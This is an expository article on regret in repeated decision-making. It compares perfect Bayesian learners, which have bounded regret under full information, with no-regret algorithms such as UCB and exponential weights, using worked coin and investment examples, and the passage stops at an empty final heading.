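# Bayesian and no-regret learners: when regret stays bounded and when it grows with time

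## Regret, priors and the two kinds of feedback

Regret is the payoff a learner loses by not knowing the best course of action from the start. A learner here is any person or program that makes a choice, observes at least part of the result, and chooses again. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use regret to compare methods for making repeated decisions, such as which treatment to give the next patient, which advertisement to show the next visitor, or how to divide money among assets each morning.

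Economists have mostly studied Bayesian learners, who start with a list of possible models of the world and shift belief among them as evidence arrives. Computer scientists have mostly studied no-regret learners, which assume little about the world and aim only to shrink their average loss against some benchmark towards zero. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) describe the two literatures as almost entirely separate, and put both kinds of learner into one market to see which would last.

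### A repeated decision and what the learner sees

The basic problem has T rounds and K actions. In each round the learner picks one action and receives a payoff. In the simplest version, each action has a fixed average payoff that the learner does not know, and its payoffs vary randomly around that average, independently in each round. The gap of an action, written Δ, is the best average payoff minus that action's average payoff.

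Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. In each round the learner bets on heads or tails, and earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. Betting heads earns 0.6 on average and betting tails earns 0.4, so tails has a gap of 0.2.

The difficulty of such a problem depends heavily on feedback. Under full-information feedback, the learner can see after each round what every available action would have earned. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the stock market as the standard case. An investor who holds one portfolio can use the day's prices to work out how any other portfolio would have done. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never finds out how the same patient would have fared on another. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot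 machine. The problem is usually pictured as a row of these machines, which is why actions are called "arms".

Under bandit feedback, unlike full information, a learner that stops trying an action stops learning about it. It must therefore sometimes take actions that look inferior in order to check that they are, and this exploration lowers its payoff. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

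Many problems fall between full-information and bandit feedback. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a shop that sets a price for each customer. When a customer buys, the seller learns that they would also have bought at any lower price, but not whether they would have bought at a higher one. The structure of a problem can even turn bandit feedback into full information. In the coin game, a learner who bets heads and loses knows that tails would have won.

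### Priors, posteriors and relative entropy

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over the models it considers possible. Suppose it knows that the coin is one of two: a heads-coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, or a tails-coin that lands heads with probability 0.4. It gives each a prior weight of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to one. After one head the products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. These new weights are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next toss. A second head raises the heads-coin's weight to 0.69, and a tail after that brings it back to 0.60.

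With posterior weights of 0.60 and 0.40, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the learner bets heads.

How fast the posterior settles depends on how different the models are, and relative entropy (also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures that difference. For a true distribution q and a model θ over S possible outcomes, it is

D(q‖θ) = Σₛ qₛ ln(qₛ/θₛ),

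the average, under the truth, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural. Relative entropy is zero only if the model matches the truth exactly, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen.

If the heads-coin is the true one, the relative entropy of the tails-coin is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081 nats. Each toss adds 0.081 on average to the log odds in favour of the truth. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one. If the coins' probabilities of heads were 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the relative entropy would be about 0.0008 and learning would take roughly a hundred times as long.

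### Three measures of regret

Regret, with no adjective, compares the learner with someone who knows the true model and takes the best action in every round. Writing μ* for the best average payoff,

Regret(T) = T·μ* − expected total payoff of the learner.

Each play of an inferior action adds that action's gap to the total. Regret is therefore each action's gap times its expected number of plays, summed over all actions. A learner that bets tails on the heads-coin 15 times has a regret of 15 × 0.2 = 3, no matter when it made those bets. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity pseudo-regret, and much of the technical literature follows them.

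Hindsight regret uses a different benchmark, the single fixed strategy that turns out best once all the outcomes are known. This benchmark doesn't require a true model. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff as he likes in each round. The machines have no true average payoff, but it is still possible to work out afterwards which one would have paid the most.

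*Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) defines Bayes regret as the regret under a fixed model, averaged over models drawn from the prior.

The coin game shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the heads-coin is the true one, the prior is even, and the learner bets heads in all ten rounds.

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | Heads is the best bet in every round |
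| Hindsight regret, in a run with 4 heads | 2 | The learner earned 4; tails would have earned 6 |
| Hindsight regret, averaged over all runs | 0.47 | Tails come out ahead in about one run in six |
| Bayes regret | 1 | Regret is 0 under the heads-coin and 10 × 0.2 = 2 under the tails-coin |

The play is the same in every row, and only the comparison has changed.

### Why a bound on one is not a bound on another

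Most theorems about learners give an upper bound on one of these quantities, which readers can easily mistake for a bound on the others. Some bounds do carry over. Expected hindsight regret is never smaller than regret, because a benchmark chosen after the fact does at least as well as one chosen beforehand, so any upper bound on expected hindsight regret also applies to regret.

Low regret does not guarantee low hindsight regret, as an example from Seldin shows. Suppose that every action pays off like a fair coin, independently of the others. The learner's choices don't change its expected payoff, so its regret is exactly zero. Yet with K actions, some action will have had a lucky run, and for large K the expected hindsight regret after T rounds is about √(½·T·ln K). With only two actions and 1,000 rounds it is about 9, and the learner could not have avoided it. Slivkins notes that when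 payoffs are random, regret bounds of order √T carry over to hindsight regret, but bounds of order log T do not in general. Luck alone can produce fluctuations of order √T, which grow faster than log T.

The size of the discrepancy depends on the problem. In the coin game it shrinks towards zero with more rounds, because a majority of tails becomes less and less likely. In the investment problem of Easley and colleagues, even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some expected hindsight regret, but it stays below a constant that depends only on the number of possible outcomes.

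Between Bayes regret and regret the obstacle is the prior weight on the truth. Bayes regret is a weighted sum of regrets, none of them negative, so the true model's share cannot exceed the whole. If the true model has prior weight λ, then

regret under the true model ≤ Bayes regret / λ.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, use this division to turn a Bayes-regret bound into one that holds for any family of environments with positive prior probability. When that probability is small, the resulting bound can be too weak to help. For example, a Bayes regret of 10 and a prior weight of one in a thousand guarantee only that regret is at most 10,000, which is already the maximum over 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the prior spreads over a continuum of models, each single model has weight zero, so the division is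 impossible.

Averaging over a prior can make regret grow faster with T than it does for a fixed model, because fixed-model bounds often contain the factor 1/Δ and a continuous prior includes models with tiny gaps Δ. Atsidakou and colleagues report that good bandit algorithms have regret of order log T for a fixed model. For suitable continuous priors, the best possible Bayes regret grows like the square of log T, as the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved in 1987.

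A learner can be the best possible on average over the prior and still do poorly on particular models. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) shows this for simple regret, the expected shortfall of one final choice after T rounds of experiment. Good methods make simple regret fall exponentially in T on any fixed model, but the method that minimises average simple regret over the prior does not achieve that rate. However, under technical conditions, the Bayes regret for the least favourable prior equals the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee (Foster and Rakhlin, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023).

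### What "no-regret" leaves open

A learner is usually called "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Despite the name, its total regret may still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

The table below compares four growth rates. The coefficients (10 for the constant, one tenth for the linear case) are illustrative, and the logarithm is natural.

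| Total regret after T rounds | Total at T = 1,000 | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per round at T = 1,000 | Per round at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Logarithmic: ln T | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.0069 | 0.000014 |
| Square root: √T | 32 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Linear: T/10 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every row except the linear one describes a no-regret learner. After a million rounds, the constant and square-root learners have nearly the same average regret, differing by less than a thousandth of a unit per round. Their total regret differs by 990 units, however, and that gap keeps growing. Whether this matters depends on whether the decision-maker cares about average or total regret.

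Coefficients also matter. Logarithmic regret eventually exceeds constant regret, but the constant can be large. In the table, logarithmic regret stays below the constant until about round 22,000, and with a larger constant it could stay lower for far longer.

### The puzzle

A perfect Bayesian is a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior over finitely many models that gives the true one positive probability. Easley and colleagues prove that in their market, where everyone sees every outcome, the expected regret of such a learner stays below a fixed constant no matter how long the market runs. They compare it with the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, or UCB, a standard no-regret method for bandit problems that plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its average payoff. Even if UCB used the same list of models, treating each as an arm, its regret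 guarantee would still grow with log T.

For bandit problems with no prior knowledge of the payoffs, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any learner that does reasonably well on every such problem must have regret of at least order log T. This lower bound matches the upper bound, which alone would not prove that regret grows. The perfect Bayesian and UCB both come to choose the best action almost all the time, but only the Bayesian's total loss stays finite as T grows.

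Comparing the Bayesian with UCB changes three things at once. The Bayesian starts with a short list that contains the truth, while UCB in its ordinary form has no list. The Bayesian also sees how every portfolio in the market would have done, but UCB uses only the payoff of its own choice. Finally, the Bayesian chooses by Bayes' rule and UCB by optimistic estimates.

A learner can have bounded regret without a prior. *Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) considers follow-the-leader, a rule that picks the action with the best average payoff so far and uses neither a prior nor Bayes' rule. Its regret is bounded when payoffs are random, there is a single best action and the learner has full information. Under bandit feedback, the same rule has linear regret, because a few unlucky draws can make the best action look worse than another, and a learner that never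 tries it again never discovers the mistake.

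## Why a Bayesian who sees every outcome has constant regret

Follow-the-leader has bounded regret only if there is a single best action. A perfect Bayesian with a logarithmic payoff, such as an investor whose wealth compounds, has bounded regret without this condition. The short proof of this also leads to a bound for ordinary payoffs, such as winning or losing a bet.

### Logarithmic payoffs

Suppose one of S outcomes occurs in each round, and an investor divides all its wealth among S bets, one on each outcome. Only the bet on the outcome that occurs pays. If outcome s occurs and the investor put a fraction pₛ of its wealth on it, its wealth is multiplied by pₛ divided by the price of that bet. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication across rounds into addition. Every investor faces the same prices, so they cancel when we compare two investors, and we can treat the payoff of a round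 as ln pₛ.

The fractions add up to one, so they are also a probability forecast. Statisticians reverse the sign of the same quantity, call it log loss, and use it to score forecasts that involve no money.

An investor who knows the true distribution q does best on average by betting in proportion to q. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, that means putting 70% of wealth on heads and 30% on tails. Any other division p does worse by an average of D(q‖p) per round, where D is the relative entropy. A Bayesian doesn't know q, so it bets its predictive probabilities, the average of its models' probabilities weighted by the posterior.

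### The mixture argument

Let the prior contain M models with weights λ₁ to λ_M. One of them is the true model q, and its weight is λ. Take any sequence of T outcomes, and write Pₖ for the probability that model k gives to the whole sequence. The mixture probability of the sequence is

P_B = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λ_M P_M.

The Bayesian's total payoff is ln P_B because its probability for each outcome is the mixture probability of the sequence including that outcome, divided by the mixture probability of the sequence before it. Multiplying these ratios over T rounds cancels everything except P_B, the mixture probability of the whole sequence.

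One term of the sum is λP_q, and no term is negative, so P_B is at least λP_q. Taking logarithms gives

ln P_q − ln P_B ≤ ln(1/λ).

The left side is how far the Bayesian trails an investor who knew q from the start. The bound does not depend on T, and it holds for every sequence of outcomes. With three equally weighted models, the Bayesian never trails by more than ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

Easley and colleagues prove the same inequality in terms of money. The Bayesian always has the wealth it would have had if it had split its starting wealth among M fund managers in proportion to the prior weights, with each manager betting on one model forever. The manager with the true model starts with a share λ of the wealth, so even if all the others lose everything, the Bayesian has λ times the wealth of someone who gave everything to that manager. This is the second part of their Theorem 5.3, that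 the regret of a perfect Bayesian minus that of an investor who plays q is bounded above on every path.

The argument is much older than its use in markets. The computer scientist Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, traces the version for forecasts to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1978. Averaging the inequality over sequences drawn from the truth gives

expected total of D(q‖pₜ) over all rounds ≤ ln(1/λ),

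where pₜ is the Bayesian's forecast in round t. In Hutter's setting, outcomes may depend on earlier ones in any way, and the list of models may be infinite, provided that the true one has positive weight. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the result to infinitely many possible outcomes, as long as one can number them.

The proof uses full information in the updating step, where the Bayesian sees the outcome whatever it bet. If a learner's evidence depended on its own actions, it could still apply Bayes' rule, but poor actions might leave it with too little evidence to correct them.

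The bound limits how far the Bayesian can fall behind, though it may be far ahead for a while. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models, a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads, a pair taken from a proof in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*. The fair coin is the true one. If the first ten tosses are all heads, the Bayesian has bet heavily on heads and leads an investor who knew the truth by 6.24 nats. If the eleventh toss is tails, it loses 6.93 nats to that investor in one round and ends up 0.69 nats behind, which is ln 2, the most the bound allows.

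### How the loss builds up

Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for the shortfall at any moment:

shortfall so far = ln(current posterior weight of the true model / its prior weight).

The posterior weight cannot exceed one, which gives the bound again. If no other model on the list makes the same predictions as the truth, the true model's weight goes to one and the shortfall converges to the bound, ln(1/λ).

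Easley and colleagues simulate a market in which q = (0.7, 0.3) and one investor starts with equal weights on the models (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The table shows such an investor in a run where the first outcome occurs exactly 70% of the time.

| Rounds | Posterior weight of the true model | Shortfall so far, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
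| 200 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 0.99998 | 1.10 |

Almost all of the loss comes in the first 200 rounds. Each round, a wrong model's log odds relative to the true model fall on average by its relative entropy, which is only 0.028 nats for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.022 for (0.6, 0.4), but this is enough to make its weight shrink exponentially. After 500 rounds of this run, the odds against (0.8, 0.2) are about 1.3 million to one. Actual runs fluctuate around this path, and a wrong model can temporarily gain weight, but over t rounds the fluctuations in the log odds are only of order √t, while the average decline is of order t.

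The forecast's error is proportional to the weight of the wrong models, and when that weight is small, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The regret per round therefore also shrinks exponentially, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

The final total regret does not depend on how similar the models are. A model close to the truth takes longer to rule out, but it adds less regret per round until then. With two equally weighted coins, the total regret under logarithmic loss approaches ln 2 whether their probabilities of heads are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.51 and 0.49.

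No other learning rule could remove this regret. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no predictor has a smaller expected loss than the Bayesian, averaged over the models with the prior weights. If M distinguishable models have equal weights, the Bayesian's regret, averaged over the models, approaches ln M. Any other learner therefore has regret of nearly ln M or more under at least one of the models in the long run.

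### Adding the cost of hindsight

So far the benchmark has been an investor who knows q. The market theorems of Easley and colleagues use hindsight regret, which instead compares an investor with the best fixed division of wealth for the outcomes that occurred. That division matches the observed frequencies q̂. If 74 of 100 tosses land heads, the best fixed bet puts 74% of wealth on heads, even if the true probability of heads is 0.7.

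Even an investor who plays q throughout trails this benchmark, and the shortfall after T rounds is T·D(q̂‖q). Its average follows from the size of ordinary sampling error. When q̂ is close to q, T·D(q̂‖q) is about half of

Σₛ (nₛ − Tqₛ)² / (Tqₛ),

where nₛ is the number of times outcome s occurred. This sum is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. The count nₛ has variance Tqₛ(1 − qₛ), so each term averages 1 − qₛ and the whole sum averages S − 1. Half of that is (S − 1)/2. More rounds bring the frequencies closer to q, but they also multiply the cost of any remaining difference, and the two effects cancel.

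In the proof of Theorem 5.2, which bounds the expected hindsight regret of playing q, Easley and colleagues obtain the same value plus a term that vanishes as T grows. That term depends on q and can matter early on, especially when some outcomes are rare. A cruder bound holds for any T and any q. Relative entropy never exceeds the chi-squared sum divided by T, so the expected hindsight regret is at most S − 1.

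The regret has no upper limit on individual runs. If the 0.7 coin landed tails ten times in a row, the investor who plays q would be 12 nats behind someone who had bet everything on tails. Such runs are rare. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) gives the limiting distribution of the regret for S outcomes as a gamma distribution with shape (S − 1)/2 and rate one. With two outcomes, the regret after many rounds exceeds 1.9 nats about one time in twenty.

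Adding the two parts gives the constant bound in the first half of Theorem 5.3:

expected hindsight regret ≤ ln(1/λ) + (S − 1)/2 + a term that vanishes as T grows.

For q = (0.7, 0.3) and three equally weighted models, this bound is ln 3 + 0.5, about 1.6 nats. The 0.5 is slightly too low for the first few rounds. The exact hindsight term is 0.61 after one round and peaks at 0.64 after two, so a bound of 1.74 nats covers every round. The actual hindsight regret is well below that bound at first, because the Bayesian has lost almost nothing yet to the investor who knows q.

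### From logarithms to ordinary choices

Most decisions are less fine-grained than dividing wealth among bets. When a person decides whether to take an umbrella, a slightly wrong forecast does no harm unless it changes the choice. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the Bayesian takes the action with the highest expected payoff under its forecast p. Let r be its expected loss in that round compared with the best action under the true distribution q.

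Under the forecast, the chosen action looks at least as good as the best one. The loss r can therefore come only from the difference between p and q, and since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is at most Σₛ|qₛ − pₛ|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this sum is at most √(2D(q‖p)). Hence r² ≤ 2D(q‖p). The total relative entropy over all rounds has an expected value of at most ln(1/λ), so

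expected total of r² over all rounds ≤ 2 ln(1/λ).

Hutter proves this inequality, which limits the sum of squared losses. Regret is the sum of the losses themselves, and many small losses can have a large sum even if their squares do not. A gap rules this out. If the best action is ahead of every other by at least g on average, then r is either zero or at least g, and in both cases r is at most r²/g. Therefore

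regret ≤ 2 ln(1/λ) / g.

This bound also does not depend on T. If the learner has finitely many actions and the same distribution generates every round, such a g always exists, because choosing any of the actions tied for best adds no regret. A perfect Bayesian with full information therefore has constant regret in every such problem.

In the coin game, where the gap g is 0.2 and the prior weights are equal, the bound is 2 × 0.693/0.2, or about 6.9. The Bayesian bets on whichever side has come up more often. If it settles ties at random, its expected number of wrong bets over an infinite run is exactly 1/(2g²), or 12.5, which makes its total regret 1/(2g), or 2.5. The bound is about 2.8 times the actual regret, but both are proportional to 1/g. For coins of 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is 0.02 and the regret rises tenfold to 25.

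When the gap between two models halves, a learner needs about four times as many rounds to tell them apart. Under logarithmic payoffs, the loss per round is roughly the square of the forecasting error, so it falls to about a quarter and total regret doesn't grow. With all-or-nothing bets, a wrong bet loses the full gap, so halving the gap only halves the loss from each mistake, and total regret can roughly double.

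In ordinary choices, regret can also be much lower than the bound. With the models (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the learner should bet on the first outcome whichever model is true. Its regret is zero from the start, even though its posterior takes hundreds of rounds to settle.

Hutter gives a different gap bound for predicting a binary outcome. If the true probability always differs from one half by more than ε, the expected number of extra errors is at most ln(1/λ)/ε². For the 0.6 coin this is about 69, ten times the bound above. The bound holds because the Bayesian's forecast must be off by more than ε whenever it predicts the less likely outcome, and the sum of its squared forecasting errors is bounded.

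### When there is no fixed gap

A bound with g in the denominator is weak when g is tiny. With two actions, regret after T rounds also cannot exceed gT. For a given T, the two bounds together allow the most regret at the gap where they are equal, and both are then √(2T ln(1/λ)). With a prior weight of one third and 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.015 and the regret allowed is about 148. The limit is lower at smaller gaps because each mistake adds less regret, and at larger gaps because mistakes are easier to avoid.

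Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had already derived the same square-root expression for any number of actions, without assuming a gap, as Hutter reports. Hutter's own bound replaces T with the difficulty of the problem. Writing loss for one minus the payoff, L for the total expected loss of a player who knows the truth, and D for ln(1/λ), it is

regret ≤ D + √(4LD + D²).

If the informed player loses half the time over 10,000 rounds, this gives 149, nearly the same as the earlier bound. If the informed player's total loss is only 100, it gives 22.

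When the informed player never loses, the bound is 2D, which does not depend on T. Hutter gives a sharper result for predicting sequences that follow a fixed rule without randomness. Each wrong prediction rules out models with at least half of the remaining weight, so the Bayesian makes at most log₂(1/λ) errors. With 1,024 equally weighted rules, that is at most ten errors.

The square root in the bound cannot be removed in general. Hutter's example has n coins, each tossed once and each with a probability of heads of 0.6 or 0.4. The prior gives equal weight to all 2ⁿ combinations, so seeing one toss does not help the learner predict the next. With 100 coins, a Bayesian that always breaks ties in favour of heads has an expected regret of 20 in the worst combination. This equals the bound exactly if D is replaced by the total squared forecasting error, which is 2. Any other deterministic predictor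 has a regret of at least 10 under some combination. The example does not contradict constant regret, because the number of models doubles with every round.

Another of Hutter's examples has only two models, and regret still grows without limit. In round t, one model gives heads a probability of ½ + εₜ and the other ½ − εₜ, where εₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/(√t·ln t). The evidence in each round is of order εₜ², and these squares have a finite sum, so the learner never finds out for certain which model is true. But a wrong bet in round t adds 2εₜ to regret, and the sum of these amounts has no limit. If the true model starts with a small enough weight, regret grows almost as fast as √T. This can happen even though one of the learner's models is true and it sees every outcome, because the distribution changes from round to round and the problem has no fixed gap.

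With logarithmic payoffs, regret for the same two models would still be at most ln(1/λ). Hutter notes that quadratic loss, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, has the same property. In both cases the learner can adjust its action gradually, and a small forecast error causes an even smaller loss.

### A continuum of models

Often the learner has no short list of models. A gambler may know only that a coin has some probability of heads between 0 and 1, and spread the prior evenly over that interval. Each value then has prior weight zero, so ln(1/λ) is infinite and the mixture argument gives no bound.

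We can modify the argument by replacing λ with the combined prior weight of the models near the truth. This works because, after T rounds, the true probability is statistically indistinguishable from values within about 1/√T of it, so the Bayesian benefits from those models nearly as much as from the true one. Their combined weight is proportional to 1/√T, and the logarithm of its inverse grows like ½ ln T. If the models vary along d independent dimensions, the weight shrinks like T^(−d/2), and the regret is about (d/2) ln T.

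Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved this in 1990 for independent rounds. As Hutter states their result, the total relative entropy is at most

ln(1/w) + (d/2) ln(T/2π) + ½ ln det J + a term that vanishes as T grows.

Here w is the prior density at the truth, and J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probabilities of outcomes change with the parameters. The bound requires the models to vary smoothly and the prior density to be positive at the truth. Under further conditions, Clarke and Barron obtained an exact expression with 2πe in place of 2π, so the regret itself, and not only the bound, grows logarithmically.

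For a coin with a true probability of 0.7 and a uniform prior, the exact expression becomes ½ ln(T/17.1) + 0.78. The table compares it with the limit for the three-model prior.

| Rounds | Regret with a uniform prior over all coins, in nats | Limit with three equally weighted models, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Both learners use Bayes' rule and see every outcome. They differ only in their priors, which is enough to turn constant regret into logarithmic regret. Easley and colleagues point out that, in their market, a Bayesian with a continuum prior has regret of the same order as a good no-regret learner.

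The difference over the first hundred rounds is small, and the short list may leave out the coin's true probability, a risk the uniform prior avoids. If that probability were 0.65, none of the three models would be right and the guarantee of constant regret would not apply.

The logarithmic bound does not require the rounds to be independent. Hutter extends it to processes in which the probabilities depend on a fixed number of recent outcomes. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtain a comparable result for sources that may also change over time.

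### Infinitely many separate models

A prior can also give positive weight to every model on an infinite list, a case between a finite list and a continuum. The list might contain every coin whose probability of heads is a fraction. If the truth is on the list, the mixture argument applies and regret stays below ln(1/λ), a constant that depends on the true model's weight λ. Because the weights must add up to one, some are arbitrarily small, so no single constant covers every model on the list.

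*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) gives an example in which the possible truths are all sequences of zeros and ones that contain only zeros from some point on. A predictor that always gives zero and one equal probability loses ln 2 in every round. On any fixed sequence in this set, a Bayesian who gives that sequence positive prior weight has a total loss that stays bounded, so its lead over the first predictor grows without limit.

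The Bayesian's regret can grow without bound, however, if the true sequence may depend on the number of rounds, T. As T grows, the total prior weight R on sequences whose last one comes in round T or later must shrink towards zero. There are 2^(T−1) ways for the first T symbols to end in a one, and together they share at most R. At least one of them therefore has a mixture probability of no more than R/2^(T−1). If the true sequence begins that way, the Bayesian has lost at least (T − 1) ln 2 + ln(1/R) by round T, while the rival has lost T ln 2. The Bayesian is then behind by at least ln(1/R) − ln 2.

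Once R has fallen to one in a thousand, this is 6.2 nats, and it keeps growing as R shrinks. A different prior can slow the growth but not stop it, so even with the best prior, the Bayesian's shortfall against the rival has no bound that holds across all rounds and truths. Ryabko also proves that for any set of possible truths and any rival predictor, some prior keeps the Bayesian's expected shortfall below about 8 ln T, whichever truth in the set generates the data. His lower bound may grow arbitrarily slowly, so his paper leaves open whether a logarithmic term is necessary.

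A finite list does not have this problem. With equal weights on M models, the regret is at most ln M under every model on the list, after any number of rounds.

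## No-regret algorithms that do not assume a true model

The constant bounds for a perfect Bayesian assume that one of its models is true. Research on no-regret learning usually drops this assumption and looks for algorithms whose hindsight regret per round goes to zero on every sequence of payoffs, including sequences that an adversary chooses in order to hurt the learner.

### Why the learner must randomise

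A learner that picks one action by a fixed rule cannot meet this standard. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the argument for two actions, using losses between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs. In each round, the adversary predicts the learner's action and assigns it a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. After T rounds, the learner's total loss is T. The two actions' total losses also add up to T, so the better action has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's hindsight regret is at least T/2.

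Randomising solves the problem. The adversary may know the learner's probabilities, but it has to set the losses before the learner draws its action.

### Exponential weights

Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard algorithm for this problem under full-information feedback. Suppose there are M actions, and write Lᵢ for the total loss that action i would have produced so far. The weight of action i is

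wᵢ = λᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ),

where λᵢ is a starting weight, usually 1/M, and η is the learning rate. The learner draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies every weight by exp(−η × that action's loss). If η is 0.5 and two actions with equal starting weights have lost 3 and 5, the odds in favour of the first are e to one, so the learner plays it 73% of the time.

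The regret bound has a proof much like the mixture argument. With equal starting weights, the sum of all the weights is at least the weight of the best action, exp(−ηL\*)/M, where L\* is that action's total loss. Each round also multiplies the sum by at most exp(−η × the learner's expected loss + η²/2). Comparing the two after T rounds gives

expected hindsight regret ≤ (ln M)/η + ηT/2.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to favour good actions, while a large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to recent losses. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln M/T), where it equals √(2T ln M). Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 118 for two actions and only 372 for 1,024 actions.

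The learner does not need to know T in advance. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) decreases the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t and obtains a regret bound of 4√(T ln M). No algorithm can improve much on the √T growth, because when payoffs are fair coin flips and M is large, the luckiest expert beats any learner on average by about half of the regret bound for a known T.

### What the protection costs

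In the coin game, each head multiplies the Bayesian's odds on the heads-coin by 1.5. This is the exponential-weights update with a learning rate of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The rate with the best guarantee over 10,000 rounds is only 0.012.

The table compares both rates with a Bayesian learner that bets on whichever side has come up more often and breaks ties at random. In one case the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and in the other heads and tails alternate.

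| Learner, over 10,000 rounds | Regret on the 0.6 coin | Hindsight regret when outcomes alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Exponential weights, η = 0.41 | 3.4 | 500 |
| Exponential weights, η = 0.012 | 60 | 15 |

On the alternating sequence, the Bayesian learner has a tie in every other round and wins half of those bets. In the remaining rounds, it bets on the side that has just come up and always loses. The slow version of exponential weights barely reacts to a single toss. This limits its losses here, but when the coin is random, it takes hundreds of rounds to settle on heads.

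### Bayes' rule as a special case

Bayesian and no-regret learning differ less under logarithmic payoffs (log loss). With a learning rate of 1, exponential weights multiplies a model's weight by exp(ln p) = p, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, and this is the same update as Bayes' rule. Like a Bayesian, the learner then forecasts with the weighted average of its models instead of drawing one at random.

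Van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018) note this identity in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) calls the algorithm the "Bayesian Algorithm" and points out that the sources of the forecasts need not follow any particular strategy. They could be rival analysts whose methods the learner does not know.

The mixture argument never used the fact that q was true. It therefore applies to every model k on the list:

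log loss of the Bayesian − log loss of model k ≤ ln(1/λₖ)

on every sequence of outcomes. With three equally weighted models, the limit of 1.10 nats holds against the best of them even if all three are wrong and an adversary picks the outcomes. The prior weights do not have to express belief in anything. They only determine how far the learner can fall behind each model.

### Why curvature removes the √T

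Exponential weights has a regret bound of order √T for general losses but a constant bound for log loss, because averaging different forecasts gives a lower log loss than the average of their separate losses. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. If the coin lands heads, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average, but a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. The same holds for tails. With linear losses, such as the expected loss from choosing at random between two bets, the loss of the average equals the average loss.

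Van der Hoeven and colleagues measure the effect by what they call the mixability gap, which for each round is

learner's loss + (1/η) ln Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−η × loss of i),

where the weights add up to one. Regret against choice i is at most ln(1/λᵢ)/η plus the sum of these gaps. Under log loss with η = 1, the second term is the logarithm of the learner's own forecast probability, so the gap is exactly zero. For an even random choice between losses of 0 and 1, the gap is 0.12 when η is 1 and about η/8 when η is small. To keep the sum of the gaps low over T rounds, the learner has to shrink η towards zero, but this increases ln(1/λᵢ)/η. Balancing the two produces the √T.

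The gap is also never positive for exp-concave losses, a wider class of curved losses, if η is small enough. A loss is exp-concave if exp(−α × loss) is a concave function of the learner's decision for some positive α. With any fixed learning rate η up to α, regret against a listed choice stays below ln(1/λᵢ)/η, as *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states. Investment has this property with α = 1, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the growth in wealth. This makes exp(−loss) the growth itself, which is linear in the portfolio and therefore concave.

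### Strategies that are not on the list

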